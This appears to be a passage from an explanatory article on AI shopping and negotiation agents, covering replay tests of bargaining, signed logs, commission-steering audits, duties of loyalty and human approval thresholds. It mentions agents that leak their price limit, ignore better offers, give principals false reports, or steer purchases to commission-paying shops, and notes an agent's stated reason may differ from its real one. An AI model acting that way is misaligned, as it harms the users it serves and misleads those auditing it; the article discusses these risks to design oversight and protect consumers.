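Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest requiring some form of certification and a test of whether an agent has understood its client. They compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients, and with brokers and advisers who must pass licensing exams.

Replaying a negotiation tests how well the agent bargains. In the tent prototype, the retailer's agent could pay up to $94 a tent. When no competitive supplier took part, it paid an average of $91.88 over 20 runs, and the full $94 in three of them. Every deal was within the mandate, so any single run would have looked like a success. MACH Alliance found the weakness only by looking at many runs.

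A second supplier gave the agent a rival price to bargain with. In the standard run, a rule made the agent wait for every supplier's final offer, and it chose $91.68 a tent over $92.24. Without that rule, it would have bought from whichever supplier answered first. But the losing supplier would have gone as low as $86, so the retailer paid $9,168 for tents it might have bought for $8,600. The builders knew this only because they had set the suppliers' limits themselves.

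The results of a replay also depend on how realistic its simulated opponents are. When a language model first played the prototype's suppliers, five identical runs all ended at the supplier's lowest price, because the suppliers had no reason to walk away. In that test, a buyer's agent would have looked like a superb negotiator. The builders then gave each supplier private circumstances, such as another interested buyer. Replay can show that one agent bargains better than another against the same opponents, but not what a particular real seller would have accepted.

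Logs show what happened in the actual negotiation. In the prototype, each company keeps a signed record of its side, with every entry linked to the one before so later changes are obvious. If the two records match, either company can prove what it agreed to. A full log can also reveal that an agent disclosed its limit, ignored a better offer or gave its principal a false report. During development, the builders automated the search for leaks with a test that compares numbers by value, however they are written. It caught one private figure written as "9.168k".

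A log is much less useful against an agent that never looks for the better offer. If the agent in the opening example had searched only its provider's partners, its log would contain the $450 offer but not the $425 one. An auditor would need another source of prices. Even if the log contained both offers, the agent's stated reason for choosing the more expensive one might not be the real reason.

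An independent auditor can test for steering by offering the agent the same item from two shops, at $425 and $450, and changing only which shop pays a commission. If the agent buys from whichever shop pays the commission, regardless of price, it is serving its provider. One purchase couldn't prove this, because the more expensive shop might have faster delivery or better reviews, but a few hundred such comparisons could.

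*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) offers a framework for testing an agent's loyalty by what it observably does under a contract, which avoids having to decide whether a program has loyal intentions. But an audit goes out of date whenever the provider changes the model or signs a new deal with a seller.

### Providers that also earn from sellers

An agent's provider may have a commercial reason to let it bargain badly. On a 5% commission, the $450 purchase earns the provider $22.50 and costs the user an extra $25. If the cheaper seller pays no commission, the provider earns nothing when a loyal agent buys there. Signed mandates don't remove this incentive, because the provider can collect its commission on a purchase that meets every condition in the mandate.

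The Loyal Agents initiative, run by Consumer Reports and Stanford, is trying to develop agents that act in the consumer's interest by design. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* warns that companies can optimise agents for vendors, platforms or hidden incentives. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* asks whether agents will turn into sophisticated sales funnels. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Visa among the organisations at the project's second workshop, but attending did not commit them to giving up commissions.

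The initiative borrows two legal duties. Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains that a duty of care requires reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and a duty of loyalty requires putting someone else's interests before one's own. A provider whose agent misses the $425 offer because of a careless search may have breached its duty of care. If the agent finds the offer but passes it over to earn a commission, the problem is one of loyalty, even if the search was skilful.

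Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) proposes a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents, especially in finance and health care. It reports that these companies are not required to disclose conflicts of interest and have no standard way to do so. Placing the duty on companies makes more sense than placing it on the agent itself, because the agent receives no commission that it could be made to return.

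Disclosure would be most useful at the moment of purchase. A user who reads "This shop pays us $22.50, and another has the same item for $425" can choose between the shops, whereas she learns almost nothing from a line in the terms of service saying that the provider "may receive payments from partners." The provider would have a reason to leave out the other shop's price, so an auditor would need to check its disclosures.

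Providers can fairly reply that sellers' commissions pay for agents that users get free. A ban could leave people who can't afford a subscription without an agent. But loyalty doesn't require a ban. A provider could charge every seller the same commission in dollars, so that it has no reason to favour one over another, or it could pass the commission on to the user. It would still have an interest in the user buying something rather than nothing.

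Consumer groups are trying voluntary measures in the meantime. Consumer Reports has published a standard for AI financial products that makes the consumer's financial interests the product's primary objective and gives people a right to override autonomous actions. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes the organization's discussions with the GliaNet Alliance about how to create market pressure for loyal agents. The alliance runs a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries. Such pledges attract honest providers, but a customer can't tell from the pledge alone whether a provider keeps it. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* calls for agents that resist hidden kickbacks from the other side, and the auditor's test with two shops could check for this.

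### Asking before the agent commits

A principal who approves each deal can catch mistakes that signed limits don't cover, such as buying a snowboard identical to one she already owns. She has to give her approval before the agent accepts the deal. In the tent prototype, a person must approve any payment above $9,100, but only after the agent has committed to the deal. Refusing the payment at that stage may put the company in breach of contract.

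The threshold also shows how often people might have to step in. The builders deliberately set it just below the usual total, so the standard run always stopped for approval. So did 53% to 64% of the runs in which a language model bargained. A company that approves more than half of its agent's purchases by hand saves less time than it expected.

Waiting also burdens the other side, which has to hold its offer open. If hotel guests often take a day to decide and then decline, hotels will raise their prices or make their offers expire within minutes. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is also considering how often agents should consult their users during a negotiation.

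A principal who is often asked for approval may start giving it out of habit, without reading the requests. If a check takes 20 seconds and she values her time at $20 an hour, it costs her about 11 cents. If one purchase in a hundred contains a $50 mistake and she catches every one, checking saves an average of 50 cents a purchase. If she has stopped reading and catches only one mistake in five, it saves 10 cents, less than it costs. The checks would also leave a record that she approved the mistakes she missed, which could make them harder to dispute.

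Asking users fewer and better questions would help. An agent could buy the usual printer paper at the usual price without asking, but stop if the price had risen by a fifth or the seller was new. The approval screen also needs to show more than the agent's price. A user with a $500 limit who sees "Pay $450?" will probably agree. She would have a reason to stop and think if the screen also showed that the lowest price from an independent source was $425. If ordinary code displayed that price, the agent's provider would have no say in whether she saw it.
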